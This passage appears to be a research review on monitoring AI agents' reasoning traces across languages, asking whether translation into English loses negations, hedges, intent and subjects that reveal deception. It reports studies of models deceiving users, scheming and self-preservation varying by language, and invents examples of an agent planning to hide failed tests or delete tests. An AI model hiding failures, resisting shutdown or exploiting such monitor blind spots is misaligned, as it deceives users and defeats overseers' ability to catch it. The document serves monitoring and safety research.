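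### Whether language changes what a trace reveals

Onyame and colleagues report the worst failures in low-resource languages, but the effect on their measure cannot be large. The average is 95.9%, so no language can be more than 4.1 points worse than average.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how much a model's answer depends on its trace. They used 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages and supplied the opening sentence of each trace to make the models reason in the problem's language. They then changed a number in the trace's last sentence and asked for the final answer. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model adopted the wrong number 12% of the time in English, 51% in Spanish, 57% in Japanese and 61% in Thai.

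Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces outside English, but their results vary by model. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same series adopted the wrong number more often in English (56%) than in French (46%), and a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama did so only 7% of the time in Chinese. Two Qwen3 models rarely adopted the wrong number in any language, perhaps because they had seen the problems in training.

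In another test, Zhao and colleagues removed the last third of the trace. This usually reduced the distilled models' accuracy less than a wrong number in the trace did. For the 32-billion-parameter model in Spanish, accuracy fell by 35 percentage points after the cut and by 60 after the wrong number. They suggest that a model may continue a calculation internally when the text stops, but copy a wrong result if the trace contains one.

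These tests measure whether answers rely on the trace, which doesn't show that the trace discloses everything relevant. The thyroid diagnoses also relied on their traces, and those traces left out the patient's sex.

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) comes closer to measuring disclosure. It compares what models wrote about unsolvable mathematics problems with their internal estimates of whether the problems could be solved. Gemma and Qwen models were more faithful in French and Greek than in English, while Llama-3.1-8B was most faithful in English and least in Greek. Prompting the models to consider that a problem might have no solution made all of them more faithful, with the smallest gain in English. An operator therefore can't assume that v falls as a language becomes less common in the training data, and would have to estimate it separately for each model and language.

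### What survived when researchers translated traces

Zhao and colleagues also come close to testing the translation step. They gave a model traces written in one language along with the same problem in another language, and asked for the answer immediately. In one version they inserted the original traces, and in the other they first translated them into English with Google Translate. If translation had destroyed information needed for the answer, accuracy should have been lower with the translated traces.

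It barely changed. The table gives the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter distilled model when the problem was in English.

| Language of the trace | Original trace inserted | English translation inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% | 86% |
| Spanish | 84% | 86% |
| Thai | 81% | 82% |
| Japanese | 76% | 73% |
| Bengali | 65% | 64% |
| Telugu | 41% | 37% |
| Swahili | 33% | 35% |

The differences are at most four points, or ten problems out of 250. Zhao and colleagues write that translating Swahili and Telugu traces usually made them more useful. The Swahili results weakly support this, but the Telugu results contradict it, since accuracy fell for problems in every language except German.

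Translating poor reasoning into English also did not improve it. Translated Swahili traces led to the right answer 35% of the time, compared with 86% for traces the model wrote in English.

These results are encouraging for translation, but they are a weak test of whether it works for monitoring. Digits pass through a translator almost unchanged, and the wrong-number experiment shows that these models often copy the last number they see. A translation could therefore lose most of the argument and still lead the model to the right answer. For example, dropping the second *no* from the Spanish agent's sentence would not change any digits.

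In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) checked whether their translations preserved intent. Chinese and Spanish language instructors reviewed 10 random samples and found the intent intact in all of them. But even if 26% of the translations were faulty, a sample of 10 would contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time. The study also translated test instructions into other languages, whereas a monitoring pipeline would translate untidy reasoning into English, which may be harder.

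### How often models deceive in each language

Truong and colleagues tested whether a model schemes more in languages that make up less of its training data. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays out scenarios with the model under test and another scores the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the auditor. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the instructions and scored the conversations from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more misconduct.

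Across five categories of behavior, the average score was 2.06 in Chinese, 2.08 in English, 2.63 in Spanish, 2.64 in Arabic, 2.65 in Portuguese and 3.16 in Vietnamese. The last four languages together scored 34.2% higher than Chinese and English. Truong and colleagues had no published breakdown of the training data, so they inferred from Qwen technical reports that it is mostly Chinese and English.

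Much of the gap comes from one category, self-preservation. Its average was 4.4 in Vietnamese, 3.4 in Spanish and 2.6 in Portuguese, but exactly 1, the minimum, in English, Chinese and Arabic. Those averages are multiples of one-fifth, so they could come from as few as five scenarios. Without that category, the gap shrinks to about 18%. Deception toward the user, the category closest to the subject here, varied less, from 2.03 in Chinese to 2.69 in Arabic, with English and Spanish tied at 2.41.

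The researchers reviewed 10 of the judge's scores per language and agreed with them, but they acknowledge that a single judge may score some languages more harshly. They also note that imperfect translation of the scenarios could have changed the model's behavior. Because the judge scored conversations, the results show how often the model misbehaved, which affects the base rate, but not whether a private reasoning trace would have revealed the misconduct.

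*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and examined their reasoning. It has 360 software-engineering tasks, each in Chinese and English. In half of them, the user openly asks for help misleading someone, for example by reporting a failed deployment as a success. In the other half, the user asks for something impossible, and the model deceives if it recognizes the problem but presents the goal as achievable. For these tasks, the model must return its reasoning in a field called "thought" and its answer in another field.

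Language made almost no difference on average across seven models. On the impossible tasks, models deceived in 57.1% of Chinese cases and 58.8% of English ones. When users asked for help with deception, models helped in 64.3% of Chinese cases and 63.8% of English ones. Some individual models showed larger differences. Qwen3.7-Max's deception rate on the impossible tasks was 12.8 percentage points higher in English, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of helping users deceive was 13.3 points higher in Chinese.

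The impossible tasks are the closest thing in these studies to a collection of incriminating non-English traces. Liu and colleagues mainly looked in the "thought" field for signs that the model had recognized the problem. If they found none, they counted a bad answer as a hallucination or a lack of ability. The cases they label deceptive should therefore nearly always contain evidence for a monitor, so the benchmark cannot be used to estimate v, but it would be a good starting point for testing s. Researchers could translate the Chinese "thought" fields and check whether an English monitor still detected the contradiction. However, the model may be more guarded in a field it is required to submit than in an ordinary reasoning trace.

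The evidence of deception can be just a few words, as one Chinese example shows. A user with three days for testing asked GPT-5.5 for proof that a system had no defects. In the version that pressured the model, it redefined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects within the current test scope, and concluded that the system qualified. A translator who shortened that definition to "no open defects" would hide the redefinition.

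The labels are fairly reliable. Kimi-K2.6, the language model that judged the responses, matched human labels on 46 of 50 responses to the impossible tasks and 48 of 50 responses to the other tasks. Liu and colleagues warn that the model's accuracy may differ between languages. Chinese and English are both high-resource languages, so their similar rates are weak evidence about Thai or Swahili.

### Whether lying changes how people write

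If a trace omits the plan, a monitor might still detect deception from its style. Psychologists have proposed many stylistic cues to deception, including more hedging, more negation and fewer first-person pronouns. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tested these cues on human writing in German and English. Participants argued for a statement and reported whether they believed it. The researchers counted a text as deceptive if it contradicted its writer's belief, even when the statement was true.

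The usual cues had negligible correlations with deception in both languages. Simple classifiers and large language models performed near chance on these texts, although some had done well on older collections. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that the earlier successes probably came from quirks in how researchers had gathered the data. The large language models tended to label everything truthful, and larger models did no better. When asked to reason step by step, they tended to label texts deceptive instead.

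These participants were writing for the reader they might mislead, so their texts resemble a model's final answer more than its reasoning trace. The result suggests that a monitor will seldom be able to detect deception from style alone if the model never wrote down its plan. It doesn't imply that a monitor would miss an explicit plan such as *no pienso decírselo*.

Style is even less dependable across languages. Velutharambath and colleagues review earlier research that found liars use fewer first-person pronouns in individualistic cultures and more in collectivist ones. Translation also changes style. The Spanish sentence *No pienso decírselo* has no word for "I" because the verb ending supplies it, but the English translation needs one. A monitor that counted pronouns in the English would partly measure differences in grammar between the two languages.

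## Translation tests of negation

English grammar requires a translator to add the "I" that *No pienso decírselo* leaves out, but the English sentence is still grammatical if the translator drops the "not". *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (Saadany and Orăsan, 2021) describes a real case. An Arabic tweet about starving people ended with the wish that God not forgive the person it addressed. Twitter's fluent translation asked God to forgive that person, and the error barely lowered a standard automatic quality score.

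The harm depends on which negation goes missing. The table shows the Spanish agent's sentence after a translator loses each *no* in turn.

| Lost negation | Resulting English | Likely effect on a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| *no han pasado* | "The tests have passed, but I do not intend to tell the user; they probably won't notice." | The agent seems to be keeping good news to itself. A monitor might flag the secrecy, but the failure has disappeared. |
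| *no pienso* | "The tests have not passed, but I intend to tell the user; they probably won't notice." | The agent seems honest. Only the odd last clause hints at an error. |
| *no se dará cuenta* | "The tests have not passed, but I do not intend to tell the user; they will probably notice." | The plan is intact, and a competent monitor should still flag it. |

A lost negation can also produce a false alarm. If an honest agent writes *No voy a ocultar el fallo* ("I am not going to hide the failure") and the translation drops the *no*, the monitor reads "I am going to hide the failure."

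### Errors in older translation systems

Languages mark negation in different ways. English and German mostly use a separate word, and French puts two around the verb (*ne ... pas*). Lithuanian adds a prefix to the verb. Turkish puts the marker inside the verb, like the *-ma-* in *unutmadım* ("I have not forgotten"). Finnish uses a negative verb that changes with the subject. Negation can also be part of the word itself, as in English "lack" or "unclear".

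In *It's not a Non-Issue*, Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) tested whether these differences caused translation errors. They used existing human ratings of translations by systems that competed in the 2018 and 2019 rounds of WMT, the field's main annual translation contest, covering 17 directions into and out of English. The best Lithuanian-to-English system had an average normalized score of 0.093 on sentences with negation and 0.262 on the rest. The best Finnish-to-English system from 2018 did better on sentences with negation, averaging 0.223 compared with 0.139 on the rest.

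Those scores measure overall quality, so Hossain and colleagues also compared translations from five languages with human references and counted the sentences in which the system clearly got the negation wrong.

| Translated from | Usual marker | Sentences with negation | Negation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Affix inside the verb | 460 | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian | Prefix on the verb | 164 | 11.0% |
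| Russian | Separate word | 218 | 8.3% |
| German | Separate word | 281 | 7.5% |
| Finnish | Negative verb | 185 | 2.7% |

Apart from Finnish, the languages that mark negation most like English had the fewest errors. Hossain and colleagues suggest that Finnish did well because its negative verb is easy to spot. In one Turkish example, the system dropped the negation and turned advice not to run for office into a statement that the reader was a candidate. In a Lithuanian court report, a request to overturn a not-guilty verdict became a request to lift a conviction.

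Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, had people check how their own systems translated negation. The systems were right 94.8% of the time from German into English and 91.7% from Chinese into English. Accuracy was slightly higher in each opposite direction. In three of the four directions, the main error was leaving the negation out. They also gave the models a correct translation and an altered one, and measured which received the higher probability. From English into Chinese, the correct version did so 99.0% of the time when the altered one had an extra negation, but only 92.1% when it was missing one.

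One possible cause was the training data. Tang and colleagues found that roughly 17.4% of the Chinese–English data had a negation word on only one side, often because human translators had rephrased. In a Spanish example from Hossain and colleagues, *El ladrón no estaba preocupado hasta que vino la policía* can become "The thief was not worried until the police arrived" or, equally well, "The thief only worried when the police arrived". An operator therefore can't check a translation by counting its negation words.

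### Current language models

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested six current open language models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters: three sizes of Gemma 3, two Qwen models and Llama 3.1. The main languages were English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese.

The researchers built two sets of sentences. The first has 350 pairs per language, each with two sentences that are identical except that one is negated, as in "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". The second set is more natural and starts from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. A language model reversed the polarity of each sentence (whether its main clause is affirmative or negative), and another model checked the result. They kept the 216 items that passed in all four languages.

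On the 216 items, every model preserved polarity at least 97% of the time when translating from English and at least 93% of the time when translating into English. The models preserved polarity slightly less often for negated sentences than for affirmative ones. A monitoring pipeline translates into English, so 93% is the more relevant figure. It falls between the 94.8% for German and the 91.7% for Chinese that Tang and colleagues found in 2021, but it is the minimum across six small models, and the two studies used different texts.

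The short sentences gave clearer results. Six models each translated 100 negated sentences per language, and a simple program checked the English for the expected negation word. It found the word in 599 of 600 translations from French and 587 of 600 from Vietnamese. It found the word in only 551 of 600 from Chinese, an apparent failure rate of 8%.

Nguyen and colleagues read the 49 apparent failures and found that in 44 the models had expressed the negation with an opposite or a negative prefix, such as "unclear" for "not clear", "dissatisfied" for "not satisfied" and "rarely" for "not often". That leaves at most five real losses in 600, or under 1%. A monitor should have no trouble with such translations, since "unwilling to tell the user" is as suspicious as "does not want to tell the user".

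In the earlier example, the break-even value of s, the share of traces whose incriminating content survives translation, was 0.90. If a plan depends on a single negation that survives 93% of the time, translating first is better than reading the original, provided that the translation does no other damage. At the 2020 error rate for Turkish, the negation would survive about 83% of the time, and reading the original would be better.

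### A shared internal signal for negation

Nguyen and colleagues also investigated how the models carry a negation from one language to another. As a model reads a sentence, it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. The researchers took 150 sentence pairs in one language, recorded the activation at the negated verb and at its affirmative counterpart, and averaged the differences:

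d = average of (h_neg − h_pos)

The result, d, is a direction in the model's internal space that points from affirmative to negative. The researchers then asked the model to translate a new sentence and changed its activations at one layer while it read the source:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α should add a negation to the translation, and a negative α should remove one. A translation counted as a success only if the polarity flipped, the output was in the right language and the rest of the content stayed the same.

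In Qwen3.5-9B, the direction taken from English sentences added a negation to 98% of translations of affirmative English sentences and removed it from 93% of translations of negated ones. Across all six models and sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, the same direction added negations in 48% to 100% of cases and removed them in 77% to 99%. In three models tested further, it worked at least 85% of the time on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which the researchers had not used to find or tune it.

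The direction captures more than the word "not". Nguyen and colleagues subtracted it in the 44 Chinese cases with opposites and prefixes, and the meaning flipped in 30 of them. For example, "unwilling to participate" became "want to participate". They also found single features, small components of the activation, that were nearly as effective. One feature in Gemma-3-4B responds mainly to negation words in all four languages, and changing it flipped the polarity at least 91% of the time.

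These models seem to convert *no*, *ne ... pas* or *không* into roughly the same internal signal, then express it in the form the target language requires. This is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for why they cope with markers that look nothing like the English "not", because the experiment included no older systems for comparison. Tang and colleagues had already found plenty of information about negation inside their models, which dropped negations anyway. The directions for different languages also overlap only partly, with cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they were identical.

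A control experiment hints at how the remaining errors arise. When the researchers pushed the activations equally hard in random directions, typically no negations appeared, but up to 8% of existing ones vanished. Tang and colleagues' models were also more tolerant of a missing negation than of an extra one. If this pattern holds for translation errors in general, the translations a monitor reads will drop a "not" more often than they add one.

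### Negation in real traces

The test sentences were much tidier than a reasoning trace. Each had one clear negation to preserve, and the model translated each sentence separately. For the 216 items, Nguyen and colleagues used only sentences whose English version had 6 to 30 words. They left out verbs such as "think", "believe" and "seem", and rejected sentences whose negation might be read differently in different languages. In the short French set they excluded words such as *jamais* (never) and *personne* (nobody). This makes sense for a study of internal mechanisms, but it removes many of the cases most likely to go wrong. (One of the short Chinese sentences does resemble the Spanish agent's. It means "I don't plan to ride a motorcycle to the suburbs".)

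No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give translation error rates for the harder kinds of negation, so the rest of this section mostly describes how these negations could mislead a monitor, using invented Spanish examples.

A translator can reverse the meaning of a double negation by dropping either negative. *No puedo no decírselo* means "I can't not tell them", so the agent feels obliged to speak. The agent seems free not to tell them if the first *no* is dropped, and unable to tell them if the second is. If the translator keeps each negative 93% of the time, independently, it keeps both only 86% of the time.

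Negative concord is the use of several negative words to express one negation. For example, the Spanish sentence *No se lo voy a decir a nadie* is literally "I'm not going to tell it to nobody" but means "I'm not going to tell anyone". *From No to Know* (2025) names negative concord as a particular difficulty for multilingual models, which may not have learned the pattern. A translator that treated the two negatives as cancelling out would turn a plan to tell nobody into a plan to tell somebody. But the repetition also offers some protection, since a translator that dropped *no* and kept *nadie* would write "I'm going to tell nobody", which still reveals the plan.

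Scope is the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) sets out one such contrast in logic, which for software tests would be:

- No test passed: ∀x (Test(x) → ¬Passed(x))
- Some test did not pass: ∃x (Test(x) ∧ ¬Passed(x))

Suppose an agent writes *Ninguna prueba ha pasado* ("No test has passed") in its trace but tells the user that a few tests still need work. A monitor with a correct translation can detect the understatement. If the translation instead says "Not all the tests have passed", the monitor would miss it, because the translated trace is consistent with the message.

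Even a literal translation can make the scope of a negation ambiguous. As Hossain and colleagues note, "not X and Y" in English can mean either "neither" or "not both", while its equivalent in Russian or Italian can only mean "neither". If an agent reasoning in Russian clearly decides to mention neither of two bugs, the English translation might read as a decision to mention just one. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) examined ten top systems from that year's WMT contest and found that they could also misplace the emphasis in sentences such as "it was not war that ravaged" a region. The translation then keeps the negation, but the reader may lose track of what it denies.

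Moving a negation from a verb of thinking into the clause that follows is often harmless. "I don't believe John is nice" can mean "I believe that John isn't nice", which linguists call neg-raising. *Automatic Extraction of Clausal Embedding Based on Large-Scale English Text Data* (2025) contrasts this with "predict", since "I don't predict it will rain" does not mean "I predict it won't rain". A translator has to know which verbs allow the move. *No he comprobado que el código sea seguro* means "I have not verified that the code is safe". Moving the negation gives "I have verified that the code is not safe", so the agent appears to know of a defect when it has only skipped a check. If the agent then tells the user that the code is ready, the mistranslation would make its deception look worse to the monitor than it was.

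Negation errors still occur when systems translate whole, realistic documents. Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, studied translations of German radiology reports into English. Like traces, these reports are full of abbreviations and technical terms, and they often state what is absent or uncertain. In 30 reports translated by several systems, most errors involved abbreviations, terminology, anatomy or diagnoses, and fewer involved negation or uncertainty. German and English are both high-resource languages, so this is close to a best case for translation.

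The evidence is even thinner for low-resource languages, since none of the eight languages that Nguyen and colleagues tested is as poorly covered as Swahili or Telugu. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* shows how steeply overall quality can fall between languages. It compared AI and professional translations of 148 sections of English hospital instructions. The AI translations had errors that could affect a patient's care in 7% of sections in Spanish, 41% in Vietnamese, 52% in Chinese and 92% in Somali, while the figures for professionals ranged from 7% to 20%. The study counted errors of every kind and tested only translation out of English, so it doesn't give a rate of lost negations for translation into English. Still, given these differences, it is unsafe to assume that the good results for French or Vietnamese extend to Somali.

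### Monitors that misread a correct "not"

Translating a negation accurately helps only if the monitor interprets it correctly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model asked what is not the capital of Spain might still answer "Madrid". These rates probably overstate the problem for monitoring, because the wrong answer to such a question is strongly associated with its wording, whereas a monitor reading "I do not intend to tell the user" has the relevant statement in its input.

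Small classifiers built on text encoders may be at greater risk of missing a negation. An encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that similar sentences get similar numbers. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) shows that one widely used encoder gave "Global warming is real" a higher similarity score with "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than with "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After further training on examples of negation and hedging, the scores were 0.39 and 0.85. A monitor that relied on the original encoder could confuse "I will tell the user" with "I will not tell the user", even if the translation was accurate.

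In the simple model, such mistakes lower r_E, the monitor's recall on sound translations, and leave s unchanged. They may also lower r_L, since a monitor that overlooks "not" in English could easily overlook *no* in Spanish. Translating first would then gain or lose little compared with reading the original, but both methods would miss more deception.

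## Translation tests of hedging, stated intent and omission

Changing a hedge in translation alters how certain a sentence sounds, from "might" to "probably" or from "probably" to plain fact, but doesn't reverse its meaning as losing a negation does. The harm depends on what the hedge applies to and what the agent does next. Losing *probablemente* would not hide the Spanish agent's plan, but in the invented cases below, a changed hedge could mislead a monitor.

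| Trace, with a correct translation | Faulty translation | What the agent does | Likely effect on a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El arreglo quizá funcione.* ("The fix may work.") | "The fix works." | Tells the user that the fix works | Misses the overclaiming, because trace and message now agree |
| *No voy a mencionarlo.* ("I'm not going to mention it.") | "I might not mention it." | Leaves it out | May miss the plan, which now looks undecided |
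| *Podría haber un fallo.* ("There could be a bug.") | "There is a bug." | Tells the user that it has not confirmed any bugs | Suspects an honest agent of hiding a bug |
| *Podría borrar la prueba.* ("I could delete the test.") | "I will delete the test." | Repairs the code instead | Suspects an agent that only considered an option |

### Why hedges differ between languages

English speakers hedge mostly with modal verbs such as "might", adverbs such as "probably" and phrases such as "I think". Other languages have similar tools, but the degrees of certainty they express don't always match the English ones. The German verb form *dürfte* marks something as likely, and a translator has to choose between "will probably", "should" (which can also express a duty) and "might" (which is too weak). Spanish speakers can put a guess in the future tense. *El servidor estará caído* can mean "The server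 is probably down", but its literal translation is "The server will be down". A monitor given the literal translation could misclassify a guess about an outage as a plan to cause one.

Some languages also have evidentials, which mark how the speaker knows something. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, describe the usual contrast between two Turkish past-tense endings. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means "Ahmet saw Ali" and suggests that the speaker witnessed it. Changing *gördü* to *görmüş* indicates that the speaker inferred it or heard it from someone else. Suppose an agent reads a colleague's summary and writes *Testler geçmiş* ("Apparently the tests passed"), then tells the user that it ran the tests itself. If the translation is just "The tests passed", the monitor loses the sign that the agent got the result second-hand.

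A translator can't just write "apparently" for the indirect ending and nothing for the direct one, because the choice of ending also expresses how far the speaker trusts the source. Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that attributed news to either a trusted source, such as a text message from the municipality, or a doubtful one, such as a neighbor. Although all of the news was second-hand, 68% of the answers that used either ending had the direct one when the source was trusted, compared with 52% when it was doubtful.

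Ten language models did the same task much less consistently. The largest Gemma model moved in the same direction as humans, but only from 98.5% to 88.9%, and another model moved the opposite way. The task involved filling a gap rather than translating, but the result affects how much a Turkish trace can reveal, since a model may pick an ending out of habit. Japanese similarly requires a marker in statements about other people's feelings, such as "My mother is lonely", and *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (2025) describes models that leave it out.

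### Hedges in human translation

Human translators sometimes adjust how much doubt a text expresses to suit their readers. *To hedge or not to hedge* (Kranich, 2011) compared English popular science articles with their German translations and with articles written in German. The English articles had many more hedges, especially ones that signal more doubt, such as "maybe", while German writers preferred ones that signal less, such as "probably". The translations fell in between. *These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results* (Kranich and Bicsár, 2012) made the same comparison for letters to shareholders and found that the translations closely followed German habits.

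Both studies cover translation into German, but a monitoring pipeline translates into English, where the same adjustment would add hedges. Kranich and Bicsár quote a financial specialist who said that when German colleagues write in reports that they will do this or that, "we soften all that." If a translator softened *Ich werde es nicht erwähnen* ("I will not mention it") to "I would rather not mention it", a monitor might overlook the decision.

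There is some reason to expect less of this in traces. Kranich and Bicsár separate hedges that express real doubt, as in a forecast that growth "is likely to plateau", from hedges that make a claim more polite or modest. They expected cultures to differ mainly in the second kind. A model has little use for those in a private trace, except when it is drafting a message to the user.

Translators can also drop a hedge. *Evidential English adverbials and their French equivalents in a specialised parallel corpus* mentions such omissions for English adverbs in economic texts, and notes that the adverbs' meaning is then lost. *ACES* (2022), a collection of deliberately flawed translations, pairs a German sentence saying that a freedom "could end" (*könnte*) with an incorrect translation saying that it "will end". Its compilers made such errors by hand to test automatic quality scores, so the collection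 does not show how often they occur. No study appears to have measured how often current translation systems change the strength of a hedge.

Counting hedge words would not give that figure either. Truong and colleagues, who trained a text encoder on negation and hedging, point out that a call for further research can express strong doubt without any hedge words.

### How rewriting removes doubt

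The best recent figures on how language models handle hedges come from rewriting within English, not from translation. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) gave three models 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 marked phrases, such as "possible pneumonia". The models either summarized each document for another clinician or rewrote it in plain language for the patient. The researchers checked whether the findings that remained kept their original level of certainty.

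Depending on the model and task, 34% to 46% of uncertain statements kept their uncertainty. The models turned another 38% to 45% into definite statements and made at most 2.2% more doubtful. Explicitly telling the models to preserve uncertainty raised the share that kept it to between 43% and 63%, but 24% to 40% still became definite. The models did worse when writing for patients, which involves heavier rewriting.

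These rates are probably too high for translation, because a translator that works sentence by sentence doesn't need to shorten or simplify the text. The benchmark also covers more than hedging, since 35% of the marked phrases were denials such as "no evidence of". Rules picked out the phrases automatically, and human reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. The results are most relevant to an operator who saves money by asking the translator for an English summary of a long trace. Such a summary could easily turn "There could be a bug" into "There is a bug", and asking the model to keep the hedges would only partly prevent this.

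Du and colleagues also asked one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the certainty of individual phrases, and it got 78% right. The model could often recognize a hedge that it would have dropped while rewriting. An operator could therefore have the translator list the hedges in each passage separately, though nobody seems to have tested that.

### How much a model's hedges mean

Losing a hedge in translation matters less if the model was using hedges carelessly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged the results for each hedge.

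The meaning of a hedge shifted between tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average confidence for a hedge differed from GPT-5's actual confidence by 0.11 on the same task and by 0.26 on a different one. Qwen3-32B was much more consistent across tasks about whether to hedge than about which hedge to use. The correlation between its hedge rankings on different tasks was 0.88 when "no hedge" was counted as one of the options and 0.27 when it was not.

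If the same is true of reasoning traces, which Liu and Cohan did not study, a translator that swaps "probably" for "perhaps" does little harm. Removing the hedge does more, especially when the monitor has to compare the trace with what the agent told the user, as with the fix that "may work".

### From a plan to a thought

In Spanish, *No pienso decírselo* is emphatic, closer to "I have no intention of telling them" than to "I won't tell them". A monitor that read the literal translation, "I don't think I'll tell them", could miss the plan. Mistranslation can also make an honest agent look deceptive. *Pensé en ocultarlo* means "I thought about hiding it", but without *en* the verb would express intention. A translator that overlooked *en* could write "I planned to hide it", even if the agent rejected the idea in its next sentence.

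The Chinese verb *yào* (要) can mean "want to", "need to" or "be going to". An agent that writes *yào shānchú cèshì* may mean that it is going to delete the tests or that the task requires it. The phrase also has no subject to show who will delete them.

Tense can be just as unclear. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) explains that when the target language requires a tense, number or gender that the source leaves open, several translations are plausible, and often only context settles the choice. The Japanese phrase *yūzā ni wa iwanai* can mean "I won't tell the user" (a plan) or "I don't tell users" (a habit or rule). The phrase has no word for "I", so in another context it could be about someone else.

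No study appears to report how often current translators get intention or tense wrong. Researchers have measured errors with missing subjects, and the rates are high.

### Who intends the act

Chinese and Japanese speakers often leave out a pronoun that the context makes clear, an omission linguists call a zero pronoun. English usually needs a word there, so the translator has to work out who is acting. In *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, Li, Chen and He (2026) had seven models translate 120 short Chinese extracts containing 269 zero pronouns. Two native Chinese speakers judged the translations, because language models had proved unreliable judges.

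None of the models translated even half of the gaps correctly. The researchers then warned the models about zero pronouns, and finally marked each gap in the text. The table gives the share of gaps that each of four models translated correctly.

| Model | Plain text | With a warning | With the gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3% | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.6% | 47.2% | 65.4% |
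| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.6% | 54.9% | 79.0% |
| o4-mini | 38.1% | 50.4% | 77.8% |

A warning is easy to add and helped the two reasoning models considerably, so a pipeline should include one. Marking the gaps helped every model but is hard to automate. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the seven at locating gaps, with an F1 of only 37.6%.

One of DeepSeek-R1's errors would be especially damaging in a trace. The Chinese speaker was describing someone else, who misses his uncle and has become talkative. The model's translation of the plain text began "I was just thinking of Uncle" and also described the speaker as talkative. An agent might similarly write in Chinese that the user wants to hide a failure from a client, leaving out "the user" because the previous sentence mentioned them. If the translator supplies "I", the agent seems to be confessing to a plan. If the agent itself wants to hide the failure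 and the translator supplies "the user", the monitor may blame the user and miss the agent's deception.

The error rate in traces is probably lower. The extracts came from news, broadcasts, blogs and telephone calls, and often involved several people, whereas most missing subjects in a trace would be the model itself, so "I" is a good guess. Stronger models than those tested are also now available. But "I" is the wrong guess when the agent is discussing someone else's intentions, and models do not always choose correctly between "I" and "he" even in a simple text. *Efficiently Exploring Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation with In-context Learning* (2024) gives an older example, a Chinese line about one man's research with the subject left out. Qwen-14B-Chat translated it as "Our research", and produced "His" only when the researchers chose better examples for its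 prompt.

Spanish is safer because the verb ending usually identifies the subject, as in *pienso* ("I think"). However, some forms are the same for "I", "he", "she" and the polite "you", including *podría* ("could") and *quería* ("wanted"). *Quería ocultar el fallo* may mean that either the agent or the user wanted to hide the failure.

Translators can also reverse roles in languages whose verbs mark the subject. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) checked four leading models' English translations of 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture in Pali, an ancient Indian language. In one passage, the daughters of the demon Māra promise their father that they will capture a man and bring him under Māra's power. One translation was fluent but had them telling Māra, "we will bind you", which makes him the victim instead of the man.

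Metzger and colleagues found far fewer such errors than the Chinese results might suggest, recording 22 serious errors of agent or role in 6,800 translations, or about 0.3%. That is a minimum, because they fully checked only the 1,203 translations that differed most from three published human versions. Their panel of language-model judges had also missed a third of the serious errors in a trial against one author's labels. The two rates also measure different things, since many wrongly translated pronouns would not change the meaning of a whole passage.

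### Skipped sentences

If a translator skips *no pienso decírselo al usuario* ("I don't intend to tell the user"), the monitor can't recover the plan from the surrounding text. Omission was the most common serious error Metzger and colleagues found, with 52 cases. Grok 4.3 made 48 of them, affecting 2.8% of its 1,700 passages. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together made four in 5,100 translations (less than 0.1%).

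If Grok's omission rate applied to traces, a plan stated in a single passage would survive translation about 97% of the time. That is above the 90% break-even value in the earlier example, so omission alone would not make direct monitoring the better choice. But if the plan also depends on a negation that survives 93% of the time, the chance that both survive is about 90%, which is no better than break-even. These figures assume that omissions are random, whereas a translator that refuses harmful text would drop the passages the monitor needs.

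An omission can also make an honest agent look deceptive, because models often consider a bad option and then reject it. For example, an agent might write "I could report that the tests passed. That would be dishonest, so I'll explain the failure." If the translator drops the second sentence, the monitor receives only the option that the agent rejected. Merging the two sentences into "I considered how to report the tests" would remove both the dishonest option and the agent's rejection of it.

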